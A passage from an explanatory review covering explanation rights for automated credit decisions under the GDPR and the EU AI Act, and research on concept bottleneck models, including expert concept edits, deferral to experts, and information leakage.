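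This is close to a counterfactual explanation as Wachter and colleagues defined it, but it is not a right to recourse. The Court offered it as one acceptable form of explanation, not a requirement, and didn't address whether the person could make the change. The expert gave date of birth, address and sex as examples of the data behind CK's score, so a statement that she would have passed if she were ten years older could meet the standard. Such a statement fits the Court's purpose of letting people contest automated decisions, because someone who wants to argue that a decision was unfair may learn most from a feature they can't change.

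The judgment also helps people correct errors. The opening words of Article 15 give people a right to see and check their data, separate from the right to an explanation. If the score sent to CK differed from the one used for the refusal, the company must also explain how it reached the score it used. But enforcement was slow. The Court ruled more than five years after the Austrian order, and the case then had to return to Vienna.

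### Who can use Article 86 of the AI Act?

The GDPR's explanation right covers only decisions made without meaningful human involvement. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice extended this to include a credit score that a lender relies on heavily when deciding whether to lend. A decision may still fall outside the rule if a loan officer treats the score as one factor among several.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act partly fills this gap. It lets people ask an organisation to explain a high-risk AI system's role in a decision about them and "the main elements of the decision taken". The organisation must have based the decision on the system's output, even if a human made the final choice. The decision must also have a legal or similarly significant effect, and the affected person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where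 other EU law doesn't already provide it.

Article 86 covers high-risk uses such as assessing creditworthiness, so someone refused credit could rely on it. A patient whose knee X-ray was graded by AI generally could not, because AI in medical devices counts as high-risk under a separate part of the Act. Even for the credit applicant, the "main elements" of the decision need not include a target figure or a change that would be enough for approval.

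The right's start date is also uncertain. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The earlier date applies to uses such as credit scoring. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, and the original Act had it applying from 2 August 2026. If the postponement doesn't cover it, applicants may already have the right. But a lender may well dispute a claim made before December 2027, arguing that its model doesn't count as high-risk until the postponed rules apply.

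### What lenders stand to lose

Dun & Bradstreet argued that it did not have to tell CK anything more because doing so would reveal a trade secret, and Austrian law generally denied people access to their data when access would compromise a trade secret. The Court of Justice rejected such a blanket exception. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. This protects a model from competitors without letting the company judge its own claim, provided the regulator or court has the expertise to assess the information. Counterfactuals also reduce the risk to trade secrets because a single one reveals very little about the rest of the model, although a competitor who collected thousands could build a rough copy.

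Lenders can also object that disclosing exact figures makes a model easier to game. An applicant who knows that 60,000 in savings is enough could borrow 15,000 from a relative for a week. This risk is a good reason to ask for six months of bank statements, but a weaker reason to hide the figure, since honest applicants need it too. The objection is stronger for features that are easy to fake and hard to check.

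The most serious of these concerns is that binding advice could cost lenders money. A lender that promised to approve anyone who saved 60,000 might have to keep the promise a year later, after defaults had risen or its own borrowing had become more expensive. If the law required such promises, lenders would probably protect themselves by asking for more than the model requires for approval, or by making the promises expire soon.

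A statement about the past, such as "On the day you applied, savings of 60,000 would have been enough," avoids most of this cost. The lender can check it against the model it used and promises nothing about next year, although the applicant still bears the risk that the model will change. A law could require lenders to give this statement along with the savings figure they have on file, and to tell applicants when no change would have been enough. The 65-year-old would then learn that saving more would not have helped, and would have good reason to consult a lawyer.

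## How does a concept bottleneck model let an expert correct a decision?

A radiologist who disagrees with an ordinary neural network can only overrule it. With a concept bottleneck model (CBM), she can find and correct the concept the model misread, and the model then recalculates the grade. This correction, called a concept edit, is a tool for the decision-maker, whereas recourse is for the person the decision is about.

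### From an X-ray to ten findings to a grade

In Koh and colleagues' knee model, the concept detector g is a standard image network trained on everyday photographs, then trained further on knee X-rays. It passes ten findings, each expressed as a number, to the label predictor h, a small three-layer network. If the radiologist replaces one of the numbers, h computes a new grade from her value and the other nine. Some other networks predict both the findings and the grade directly from the X-ray, so correcting a finding doesn't change the grade.

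The training data consist of X-rays x with the radiologists' findings c and grade y. L_C measures the error in the findings and L_Y the error in the grade. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts:

- **Independent:** g minimises Σ L_C(g(x), c), and h separately minimises Σ L_Y(h(c), y). The label predictor learns only from true findings, so it has no practice with the detector's mistakes.
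- **Sequential:** g trains in the same way first. Then h minimises Σ L_Y(h(g(x)), y), which lets it adjust to the detector's usual errors.
- **Joint:** both parts together minimise Σ [L_Y(h(g(x)), y) + λ L_C(g(x), c)]. If λ is small, the number labelled "bone spur" can drift towards whatever best predicts the grade.

The researchers tested the same designs on photographs of 200 bird species, using 112 attributes such as wing colour as concepts. The knee column gives the typical error (root mean square) in predicting a grade from 0 to 3. The scale stops at 3 because the researchers merged the two lowest grades, which they could not tell apart from the data.

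| Training | Knee grade, typical error | Bird species, share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network, no concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

Predicting through concepts did not make knee grades less accurate, but it raised the error rate for bird species by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. This is probably because radiologists use the same concepts to assign the grade, whereas nobody defined bird species by a list of 112 attributes. On the knee task, the sequential model also matched the ordinary network with only about a quarter of the training data.

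### What two corrections achieved

To test corrections, Koh and colleagues used an "oracle", a program that looks up the true value of a finding in the dataset. It corrected findings in a fixed order, starting with the one whose correction had helped most on separate validation data. Correcting two findings cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independent model did best, as one would expect, since its label predictor was trained on true findings.

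Corrections did not always help. A joint model with λ = 0.01 became slightly less accurate when it received true findings. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports that correcting several concepts could also increase a CBM's error on other datasets. Koh and colleagues found that corrections helped less when h was a linear formula, even though accuracy before correction was similar, and they could not explain why. Linear formulas are still by far the most popular label predictors, according to *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 works on CBMs. People can read the weights of a linear formula, but if the knee result holds more widely, using one makes corrections less effective.

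The "true" findings came from radiologists. Two read the grade and the joint-space narrowing, with a procedure for settling some disagreements, but only one read each of the other eight findings. Koh and colleagues took the results as a hint that one radiologist working with the model might outperform either alone, but said that showing this would take more careful human studies.

Automated knee grading still leaves many errors to correct. *KneeFS-Net* (2026) describes a network without a concept layer that grades knees from the same source. Its grade matched the reference on the full scale for 70.3% of 826 knees and was off by more than one grade for 2.8%.

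### Who names the concepts, and who labels them?

Knab and colleagues distinguish deciding which concepts to use and what they mean from teaching the model to recognise those concepts in its input. Earlier work had treated these as one task. People, language models or an automatic search can do either, but the resources required differ greatly.

Experts are the most direct source of concept labels, but labelling ten findings in each of the 36,369 knee X-rays would take more than 360,000 readings. The project that collected the X-rays reduced this work by recording most findings only for people who had at least grade 2 in one knee at some point. Koh and colleagues followed an earlier analysis in treating the missing findings as absent. Bird attributes are easier to label, so crowdworkers labelled them, but they often disagreed, for example over whether a belly was red or reddish brown. Koh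 and colleagues therefore gave every bird of a species the attributes labelled in most photographs of that species.

It takes less work to have a language model propose the concepts and a vision-language model detect them, because no one has to label any images. CLIP, the most common choice for detection, turns images and phrases into lists of numbers that can be compared. The closer an X-ray's list is to the list for "narrowed joint space", the higher the score for that concept. The method therefore depends on CLIP having learned what a narrowed joint space looks like. Knab and colleagues note that this may only replace one demanding assumption with another.

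Researchers can also let an algorithm search the data for recurring patterns and name them afterwards. This may uncover concepts that experts would miss, but it can produce hundreds or thousands of patterns, too many for a person to check. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, consider such concepts less trustworthy because nobody controls what the model learns.

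The source of the concepts also affects whether corrections work. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) generated images of two types of cartoon robot, with a known rule linking body parts to type. They trained CBMs on different sets of concepts, then replaced the detected concept values with either the true values or those given by a simulated expert who was right 80% of the time. An ordinary network was 88% accurate on this task.

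| Source of the concepts | No corrections | All corrected, perfect expert | All corrected, 80% accurate expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true rule | 84.5% | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| A list that annotators might make from a sample | 77.6% | 85.7% | 80.5% |
| The same list, labelled by CLIP | 71.9% | 53.6% | 52.3% |
| Chosen by a language model | 72.7% | 64.1% | 55.4% |

With automatic labels, even perfect corrections made the model much worse. To find out why, Skirzyński and colleagues rounded each of the model's concept scores to yes or no. Accuracy fell by a similar amount, although none of the model's answers had changed. The label predictor had been using extra information in the unrounded scores, a problem called leakage, and any correction removes that information. The same drop appeared on two real datasets. A developer who uses automatic labels to save money may therefore end up with a model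 that experts cannot usefully correct.

The problem in the second row of the table is different. The list of concepts has a gap, and an expert can't correct a concept that isn't on it. The annotators' sample contained only six of the ten foot shapes, and 40% of the test robots had one of the other four. Even with every listed concept corrected, the model was right on 77% of those robots, compared with 92% of the rest.

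### Giving each concept more than one number

Some models try to compensate for an incomplete list of concepts by storing more information about each one. For each concept, a concept embedding model (CEM) computes two vectors, or lists of numbers, from the image, one for "present" and one for "absent". It then mixes them according to the predicted probability that the concept is present. If an expert marks the concept as present, the model uses only the "present" vector, which may still contain other details of the image.

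On the incomplete list of robot concepts, the CEM started at 85.8%, compared with 77.6% for the CBM. Perfect corrections raised the CEM only to 87.6%, still short of the ordinary network. On the complete list, perfect corrections brought the CEM to 89.2% and the plain CBM to 92.0%. The CEM's vectors did contain the missing foot shapes, since a separate probe could recover them with 99% accuracy. But the vectors encoded unfamiliar shapes differently from familiar ones, and the label predictor had learned to use only the familiar encoding.

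*Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (2026) cites evidence that models which let input information bypass the concepts can also degrade significantly on unfamiliar inputs. In the paper's own test, where the inputs were half noise, label predictors that matched the true relationship between concepts and outcome could recover their performance once they received the true concepts.

### When should the system call in an expert?

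A concept bottleneck model saves a radiologist little time if she has to check ten findings on every X-ray. *Classification with Conceptual Safeguards* (Joren, Marx and Ustun, 2024) presents a system that makes a prediction only when it is confident, and otherwise picks out the concepts most worth checking.

Suppose a model estimates the probability p that a knee has severe arthritis. The developer chooses a threshold τ between 0 and 0.5. The system predicts "no" if p is below τ and "yes" if p is above 1 − τ. Otherwise it abstains, which means it makes no prediction. If the probabilities are calibrated, so that, for example, about 70% of the knees given a probability of 70% have severe arthritis, then at least a share 1 − τ of the predictions it makes will be correct.

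For this to work, p must reflect any doubt about the findings. The label predictor expects a definite yes or no for each concept, but the detector supplies probabilities, qₖ for concept k. Joren and colleagues run the label predictor on every combination of concepts c and average the results according to how likely each combination is:

p = Σ h(c) × Π qₖ^cₖ (1 − qₖ)^(1 − cₖ),

where the sum runs over all combinations, the product runs over all concepts, and cₖ is 1 if concept k is present and 0 if not. The formula assumes that the concepts contain everything in the image that matters for the label, and that the detector's doubts about different concepts are independent. Ten yes-or-no concepts give 1,024 combinations. For much longer lists, a random sample of combinations has to do.

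Here is a constructed example with two findings. The label predictor gives these probabilities of severe arthritis:

| | No bone spur | Bone spur |
|---|---|---|
| Joint space normal | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Joint space narrowed | 0.92 | 0.98 |

The detector gives a probability of 0.7 that the joint is narrowed and 0.5 that it has a spur. Averaged over whether there is a spur, the probability of severe arthritis is 0.95 if the joint is narrowed and 0.05 if it isn't, so p = 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.68. With τ = 0.1, the system abstains. A model that rounded "probably narrowed" to "narrowed" would get 0.92 or 0.98, depending on how it rounded the spur, and would predict severe arthritis even though the probability is only 0.68.

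The next step is to choose which finding to check. Joren and colleagues compute a gain for each one:

gainₖ = qₖ(1 − qₖ) × (p with concept k present − p with concept k absent)².

- **Narrowing:** 0.7 × 0.3 × (0.95 − 0.05)² = 0.170
- **Bone spur:** 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.71 − 0.65)² = 0.0009

The detector's output is less certain for the spur, but checking it wouldn't help, because whatever the radiologist found, p would stay between 0.65 and 0.71 and the system would still abstain. If she checks the narrowing instead, p moves to 0.95 or 0.05, and the system can make a prediction either way. The gain from a check is the expected reduction in the label's uncertainty, measured as p(1 − p). Checking the narrowing reduces this from 0.2176 to 0.0475, a gain of 0.170.

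Like the responsiveness score for loan applicants, which Ustun also helped develop, this method sets one input to different values and compares the model's outputs. But an applicant chooses which value to aim for, while a radiologist finds out which value is already true.

An algorithm plans the checks across all the cases on which the system abstained. It repeatedly selects the concept with the largest gain and subtracts the cost of checking it from a budget, until the budget runs out. Costs can differ, since a volunteer could confirm the colour of a bird's wing, but naming the species may take an expert. Because the algorithm ranks concepts by gain alone, one expensive check can use up money that would have paid for several cheap ones.

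### How many more cases could the system decide?

Joren and colleagues tested the method on two bird tasks and two skin tasks. The table shows coverage, the percentage of cases that received a prediction, at τ = 0.1. The last two columns are for a human help budget of 20%, which the researchers call a medium level.

| Task | Ordinary network | CBM | Safeguard, no checks | CBM, random checks | Safeguard, targeted checks |
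|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it a warbler? | 100 | 74.0 | 87.3 | 89.3 | 100 |
| Is it a flycatcher? | 82.7 | 44.2 | 36.5 | 46.2 | 100 |
| Is it melanoma? | 0 | 0 | 14.3 | 8.6 | 72.9 |
| Is it skin cancer? | 0 | 0 | 36.6 | 15.9 | 39.0 |

The method was most useful for melanoma, where neither the ordinary network nor the plain CBM was confident enough to decide a single case. It was unnecessary for warblers because the ordinary network decided every case without help. For skin cancer, almost all the benefit at this threshold came from averaging over uncertain concepts rather than from the targeted checks.

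On flycatchers with τ = 0.05, random checks gave 46.2% coverage on the plain CBM. Averaging over uncertain concepts raised coverage to 63.5%, and choosing the checks by gain instead of at random raised it further to 84.6%.

Higher coverage is only an improvement if the predictions remain accurate. Joren and colleagues plotted accuracy against coverage and reported that their method did better overall on both. But the guarantee of 90% accuracy at τ = 0.1 depends on good calibration, and the melanoma percentages are based on a test set of only about 70 images.

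Coverage also leaves out the work of checking concepts. Skirzyński and colleagues accounted for this work in a task where models judge whether completed Sudoku grids are valid, with the 27 rows, columns and blocks as concepts. They required 99% accuracy on the grids that a model decided. On low-resolution images, a CBM decided 58.8% of grids unaided. When a person checked up to three concepts on each undecided grid, coverage rose to 70.6%, or 66.6% after subtracting the share of concepts checked. Checking as many as necessary raised coverage to 88.5%, but the net figure was still 66.6% because the extra checks took as much work as they saved.

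*Learn to explain yourself, when you can* (Lockhart, Magazzeni and Veloso, 2022) describes an earlier design that handles uncertainty differently. The model predicts both the concepts and the label directly from the image. If it is unsure of the concepts, it withholds them and gives only the label. The user always gets an answer, but in those cases has no concepts to inspect or correct.

### Other ways to choose what to check

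Researchers have tried several simpler rules. Koh and colleagues checked concepts in a fixed order for knee X-rays and a random order for bird photos, and acknowledged that many of the random checks were probably irrelevant. Another common rule is to check the concept the detector is least certain about. In the two-finding example, that rule would pick the bone spur, even though checking it achieves nothing.

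*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) compares the random and least-certain rules with expected information gain, which picks the concept whose true value should most reduce uncertainty in the label. This is the same idea as Joren and colleagues' gain, with entropy as the measure of uncertainty. Under all three rules, the paper's own model, which learns how concepts occur together, improved more over a series of corrections than the other models tested.

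One correction can fix several concepts if the model represents how they are related. In *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), correcting one concept also updates the concepts it influences, so the expert has fewer left to correct. This depends on having the right causal graph, and when the true graph is unknown, the method uses one generated by its own pipeline. If the graph contains a wrong link, correcting one concept could introduce errors in others. Knab and colleagues describe another approach, in which a model stores past corrections and reapplies them to similar cases.

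### When the expert is likely to be wrong

Joren and colleagues assume that whoever checks a concept gets it right. Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025) drop this assumption in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*. Their model can pass any concept, or the final label, to a person, and it uses records of that person's past answers to learn when this is worthwhile.

For each concept and for the label, the training penalty is:

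- 1 if the model answers and is wrong, and 0 if it is right;
- d if it defers to the person and the person is right, where d is the cost of asking;
- d + 1 if it defers and the person is wrong.

Suppose the model has a 20% chance of misreading a bone spur and the radiologist has a 10% chance. If deferring adds a penalty of d = 0.05, the expected penalty is 0.20 for answering and 0.15 for deferring, so the model should defer. If d = 0.15, the expected penalty for deferring rises to 0.25, so the model should answer. It should also answer if the radiologist is more likely to be wrong than the model, however small d is.

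Programs cannot minimise this penalty directly, so Pugnana and colleagues use a smoother substitute. They prove that minimising the substitute also minimises the original if the detector and label predictor are trained independently and the predictors for different concepts share no parameters.

In one experiment, the available concepts could not distinguish a deer from a cat. When the model could defer to an expert without penalty, accuracy was 90.7% if it could defer only on concepts, 91.9% if only on the final label, and 98.4% if on both. If the concept list is incomplete, the expert must be able to override the decision as well as the concepts.

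In a second experiment, on birds, the simulated person made mistakes about the attributes, based on how unsure the original crowdworkers had said they were. Being able to defer on concepts then brought no clear advantage, though it could still help in individual cases. For one photograph of a sparrow, the model deferred on only five of its 112 concepts, and the simulated person's answers corrected the predicted species even though some of those answers were wrong.

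The method assumes that a question about wing colour takes as much effort to answer as a question about species, and it learns the habits of a single expert. A hospital would need a record of each radiologist's readings alongside the correct ones, and would probably have to retrain the model when staff changed.

### Experts who already know the answer

Most papers don't involve an expert. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), as in the work of Koh and colleagues, "intervention" means that a program replaces detected concepts with the true labels. In *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), the model describes an image in a caption and classifies the caption, and a simulated expert adds the top-ranked concept of the correct class. Accuracy on the most frequently misclassified classes rose by 12 to 14 percentage points, but choosing that concept requires already knowing the correct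 class.

*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) gives an example of an edit that a real user could make. The model labelled a picture "barbershop" because it detected a sign saying "barbershop" where there was none. Setting the concept for that sign to zero corrected the prediction. A user would only need to check the picture for the sign to know that the concept was wrong.

Extra corrections can reduce accuracy when the expert makes mistakes, a harm that tests with a perfect expert don't show. With a perfect expert, the accuracy of the CBM trained on the true robot concepts rose from 84.5% to 91.8% after at most one correction per robot, and barely changed after that. With an expert who was right 80% of the time, accuracy was 88.6% after at most one correction, 86.6% after up to three, and 86.0% when the expert corrected every uncertain concept. After the first correction, this expert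 replaced more correct values with wrong ones than the reverse. Having a fallible expert check everything may therefore work less well than having them check one well-chosen concept.

An expert's average accuracy can also be misleading. Skirzyński and colleagues had a language model correct the concepts, and it too was right about 80% of the time. The simulated expert achieved 42% of the improvement that perfect answers would have brought, but the language model achieved only 11%. Its mistakes were concentrated on whether the robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting.

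A person's corrections helped most on the concept that the detector predicted badly, which developers may be tempted to remove for that reason. When the researchers forced the label predictor to ignore knees, accuracy before corrections went up, but correcting every concept then added only one or two percentage points instead of about eight.

Simulations also assume that checking a concept is easier than judging the label. This is true of birds, since many people can see that a wing is red without knowing the species, but it is less clear for knees. A radiologist who can read all ten findings reliably could usually assign the grade herself, so the model saves her work only if it can identify the one or two she should check.

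## Do the concepts mean what their names say?

The numbers a concept bottleneck model predicts for its concepts can contain more information than the concepts' names suggest, which is called leakage. A radiologist who corrects "bone spur" assumes that its number measures only bone spurs. Koh and colleagues described their predictions as relying on the image "entirely through the bottleneck". This is true in that the label predictor receives only the concept detector's numbers, but those numbers may not measure only the named concepts.

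*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) tests an extreme case in which a model must tell odd handwritten digits from even ones using two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The researchers removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the true value of both concepts was always "no" and gave no information about whether a digit was odd or even. They trained the concept detector without the odd and even labels, then trained a second network to predict odd or even from the detector's two probabilities. The second network was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

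This was possible because the probabilities still varied from digit to digit. A digit that looks a little like a 4 gets a different probability from one that looks nothing like a 4. Together, the two probabilities roughly indicate a digit's shape, and the second network learned which combinations mostly come from odd digits.

### Defining and measuring leakage

The formal definitions use mutual information, I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Let Cᵢ be the true value of concept i, Ĉᵢ the model's representation of it, and Y the label. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, distinguishes two forms:

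- **Task leakage:** I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y). The representation carries more information about the label than the true concept does.
- **Inter-concept leakage:** I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ). The representation carries more information about another concept, j, than the true concept does.

In the digit example, I(Cᵢ; Y) is zero because the true values never change, so any information the probabilities carry about whether a digit is odd or even is task leakage.

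*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) defines scores for both forms of leakage, which are zero when there is no excess information. Skirzyński and colleagues computed these scores for their robot models. Task leakage was 0.05 for a plain CBM and 0.10 for a concept embedding model (CEM). An energy-based model scored only 0.002 because it bypassed its concepts and predicted the label from the image, so a low score doesn't prove that a model has a working bottleneck.

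*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* describes two tests based on accuracy instead. The first retrains the model after shuffling the concept labels among the images, so they carry no information about the image or its label. If the model still predicts the label well, the information must be leaking through. The second replaces the model's concept values with the true ones. If accuracy falls, the label predictor was relying on something else. The paper's model passed both tests, while a model with automatically generated concept labels leaked strongly.

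### What researchers found in 2021

The first evidence of leakage came soon after Koh and colleagues published their models. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained knee X-ray models, each with only one of the ten concepts, and compared them with a predictor that received that concept's true value. The table gives the typical error in the grade and its range across the ten concepts.

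| Model | One concept | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Given the true concept values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |
| Independent training | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| Sequential training | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Joint training | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |

With joint training, a model with any one of the ten concepts was almost as accurate as a model with all ten. The number labelled "bone spur" must therefore have encoded much of what the detector had learned about the grade. Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that independent training might be the only one of the three methods that works as intended. With independent training, the label predictor can't learn to use the extra information.

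They also found that a model can predict a concept accurately for the wrong reasons. Heatmaps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and those for "leg colour" missed the leg. This evidence is weaker. Margeloiu and colleagues warned that such heatmaps may suit concept models poorly, and one of their heatmap methods, Integrated Gradients, did little better than chance on images in Bilodeau and colleagues' tests.

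Mahinpei and colleagues also tested what happens when a concept is missing, using generated data with three independent yes-or-no facts. The label was "yes" if at least two of them were true. A model given the true values of two facts ranked a random "yes" case above a random "no" case 87.5% of the time. A jointly trained CBM with only those two concepts did so 99.9% of the time, because its two numbers also carried information about the third fact. Adding an unnamed number to hold the missing fact didn't solve the problem, because that number didn't reliably capture the third fact and sometimes contained information about the other two.

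### Why extra information could do harm

One objection to leakage is that it makes concept edits unpredictable. In some CBMs, each concept is an unbounded score. When an expert marks a concept as present, a program sets its score to a high value, typically the 95th percentile in the training data. If the score for a bone spur also reflected how worn the joint looked, the edit erases that information, even though the radiologist only meant to comment on the spur.

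Another objection is that leakage makes explanations misleading. Mahinpei and colleagues give the example of a model that diagnoses Parkinson's disease partly from "increased tremors". If the model's number for that concept strongly predicts the disease, a doctor might conclude that tremors strongly predict it, when the prediction may depend on other information in the same number. In their experiment with three facts, the label predictor also gave one concept more importance than it had in the true rule.

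Leakage may also cause edits to fail when new data differ from the training data, a risk that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues studied in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025). A likely reason is that correcting a concept doesn't always remove the leaked information, which may be meaningless for an unfamiliar image.

### Forcing the extra information out

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, argues that leakage follows from how CBMs are usually trained. This training rewards a representation zⱼ for containing everything about concept j but doesn't penalise it for containing anything else, so even a zⱼ that encoded the whole image would satisfy the training objective.

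The paper's alternative, the minimal CBM, adds a penalty to the usual losses:

L_Y + β L_C + γ Σⱼ (zⱼ − tⱼ)²,

where L_Y and L_C are the errors in the label and the concepts, and β and γ are weights. For a yes-or-no concept, the target tⱼ is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The penalty pushes all images with the same concept value towards the same number, leaving little room for anything else. The model also adds random noise to each number, which drowns out small differences.

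To measure leakage, the researchers left some known properties of the images out of the concept list. They calculated how much a model's representation reduced uncertainty about the omitted properties, beyond the reduction from the concepts alone. The table gives this further reduction and the accuracy on the label, both in percent. "Minimal" is the version with the largest penalty.

| Images | Hidden information: ordinary network | Hidden information: CBM | Hidden information: minimal | Accuracy: CBM | Accuracy: minimal |
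|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm (MPI3D) | 35.0 | 28.1 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 24.9 |
| Coloured shapes (Shapes3D) | 45.5 | 18.1 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 30.1 |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 19.8 | 18.5 | 17.6 | 73.8 | 70.5 |
| Birds | 3.8 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 77.6 | 73.5 |
| Animals | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 91.1 | 88.7 |

On the photographs, the CBM kept about as much hidden information as an ordinary network, which supports the claim in the paper's title. The penalty removed all of the measured leakage on the artificial images but much less on the photographs.

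The loss of accuracy on artificial images is expected, because the concepts there carry little information about the label and a model that used only them could not do much better. The CBM's near-perfect accuracy shows how much it relied on other information. On the coloured shapes with a small penalty, measured leakage was only 2.5%, yet accuracy was still 100%. Information about the label must have been getting through in a form that the hidden properties didn't reveal.

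*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* takes a similar approach but reports higher accuracy, not lower. Its penalty limits I(X; C), the information the concept layer retains about the image X, while the rest of the training objective preserves what is useful for the label. One version of the penalty raised the accuracy of a jointly trained CBM on birds from 70.8% to 72.7%. It also cut a leakage score, which measures how much individual concept representations reveal about other concepts, from 4.7 to 2.0.

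The two papers probably differ because the second measured accuracy with the full list of concepts, so the model needed other information less. When the researchers removed the most predictive half of the concepts, the leakage score rose to 16.3 without the penalty and 13.3 with it. It is also unclear why the penalty helps. In some cases, the plain CBMs retained *less* information about the image than the penalised ones, the opposite of what the penalty should achieve. The researchers suggest that plain CBMs discard useful information along with the rest.

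### The case for letting some information through

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake because real concept lists are almost always incomplete. For example, a model can't reliably recognise reptiles from a list that leaves out scales. A concept list is incomplete if I(Y; X | C) is above zero, meaning the image would still help predict the label even if one knew the true value of every concept. A model can use this remaining information only if some of it bypasses the concepts.

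He calls leakage *benign* if each concept's representation can be divided into a part that edits change, C̄ᵢ, and a remainder, Rᵢ, and two conditions hold:

- **Sufficiency:** I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). Together, the remainders, R, contain all the information about the label that the concepts lack.
- **Localisation:** I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ), where −i means all the other concepts. Whatever concept i adds to the prediction of the label is in the part that an edit changes.

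To encourage this kind of leakage, he adds a loss to the usual training:

L_int = average of L_Y(h(g(x) with every concept set to its true value), y).

The model must predict the label well after an expert has corrected every concept. Espinosa Zarlenga proves that minimising this loss maximises sufficiency if localisation already holds and the label predictor is flexible enough.

The loss doesn't directly enforce localisation, but he expects localisation to follow because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions, and reading a concept from the place where the edit puts it is simpler than storing it again elsewhere. As evidence, he trained an ordinary network with L_int and no concept labels for its detector to match. During training, a program overwrote 22 of the network's internal numbers with true concept values. Editing those numbers later improved the network's predictions. Without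 edits, the numbers tracked the concepts reasonably well (80.8%, where 50% is chance).

His main experiment used bird photographs with 22 of the usual 112 concepts. The strict model was an independently trained CBM. The leaky model was trained with L_int, and its label predictor received the same 22 concepts plus 500 unnamed numbers.

| | Strict model | Leaky model |
|---|---|---|
| Species identified correctly | 47.6% | 73.3% |
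| Concept detection (50% is chance) | 93.9% | 93.7% |
| Overlap with a strict model's top five inputs for each species | 4.45 | 4.31 |

The last row compares the five input concepts with the largest weights in the linear label predictor. Two strict models trained from different random starting points shared 4.45 of the five on average, so the leaky model's top five overlapped with a strict model's almost as much as another strict model's did. Without L_int, the overlap was only 2.01.

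These results show that a model can leak heavily and still detect concepts well and respond to corrections. They are weaker evidence that the strict model did badly because concepts were missing. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) used the same procedure to reduce the bird concepts to 22, and also ran tests on animal photographs with 9 of 85 concepts. The paper included a linear formula that received the true concept values.

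| Label accuracy | Birds, 22 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear formula, true concepts | 84.9% | 76.2% |
| Strict CBM, yes-or-no concepts | 47.9% | 68.2% |
| CEM | 64.8% | 91.9% |
| Marcou and colleagues' model | 68.2% | 91.8% |
| Ordinary network | 64.8% | 92.5% |

If the model detected the 22 bird concepts perfectly, it could identify 84.9% of the birds. Most of the strict model's errors therefore come from detecting the listed concepts incorrectly, rather than from concepts missing from the list. This is partly because all birds of a species have the same concept values in this dataset, so even a short list works like a code for the species. The animal data support Espinosa Zarlenga's argument better, because even perfect concepts gave only 76.2% accuracy with a linear formula, while the leaky models reached about 92%.

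### When one correction makes things worse

L_int trains a model for the case where an expert has corrected every concept. But a radiologist who wants to save time will correct only one or two. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) showed in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* that these partial corrections can do harm.

They proved that a correction can increase the error by any amount even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes. Their proof uses an example like this one. Suppose a severity score equals C + 10U, where C is 1 if a bone spur is present and U is 1 if a second finding, missing from the concept list, is present. The model passes the label predictor its detected value for the spur and an unnamed number Z, which is 1 if that value differs from U and 0 if they match. The label predictor can work out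 U from these two numbers.

Now take a knee with both findings, whose true score is 11, and suppose the detector misses the spur:

1. The detected value is 0 and U is 1, so Z = 1.
2. The label predictor sees "no spur" and "different", infers that U is 1, and predicts 0 + 10 = 10. The error is 1.
3. The radiologist corrects the spur to 1, but Z stays at 1.
4. The label predictor now sees "spur" and "different", infers that U is 0, and predicts 1 + 0 = 1. The error is 10.

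The radiologist was right about the spur, but her correction changed what the unnamed number meant. Espinosa Zarlenga had already noted that his two conditions can't guarantee useful edits, because the result also depends on how the label predictor uses its inputs. The proof shows that there is no limit to how badly such an edit can go.

To see how often this happens in practice, Verghese and colleagues trained leaky models on bird photographs, using 80 lists of 50 concepts. They corrected the concepts one by one in 512 random orders and tracked the average loss on the test photographs. With L_int, correcting all 50 concepts slightly reduced the loss on average, but in 91.2% of the orders the loss rose above its starting value at some point.

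The proposed remedy is a further loss that penalises any single correction that makes the prediction worse:

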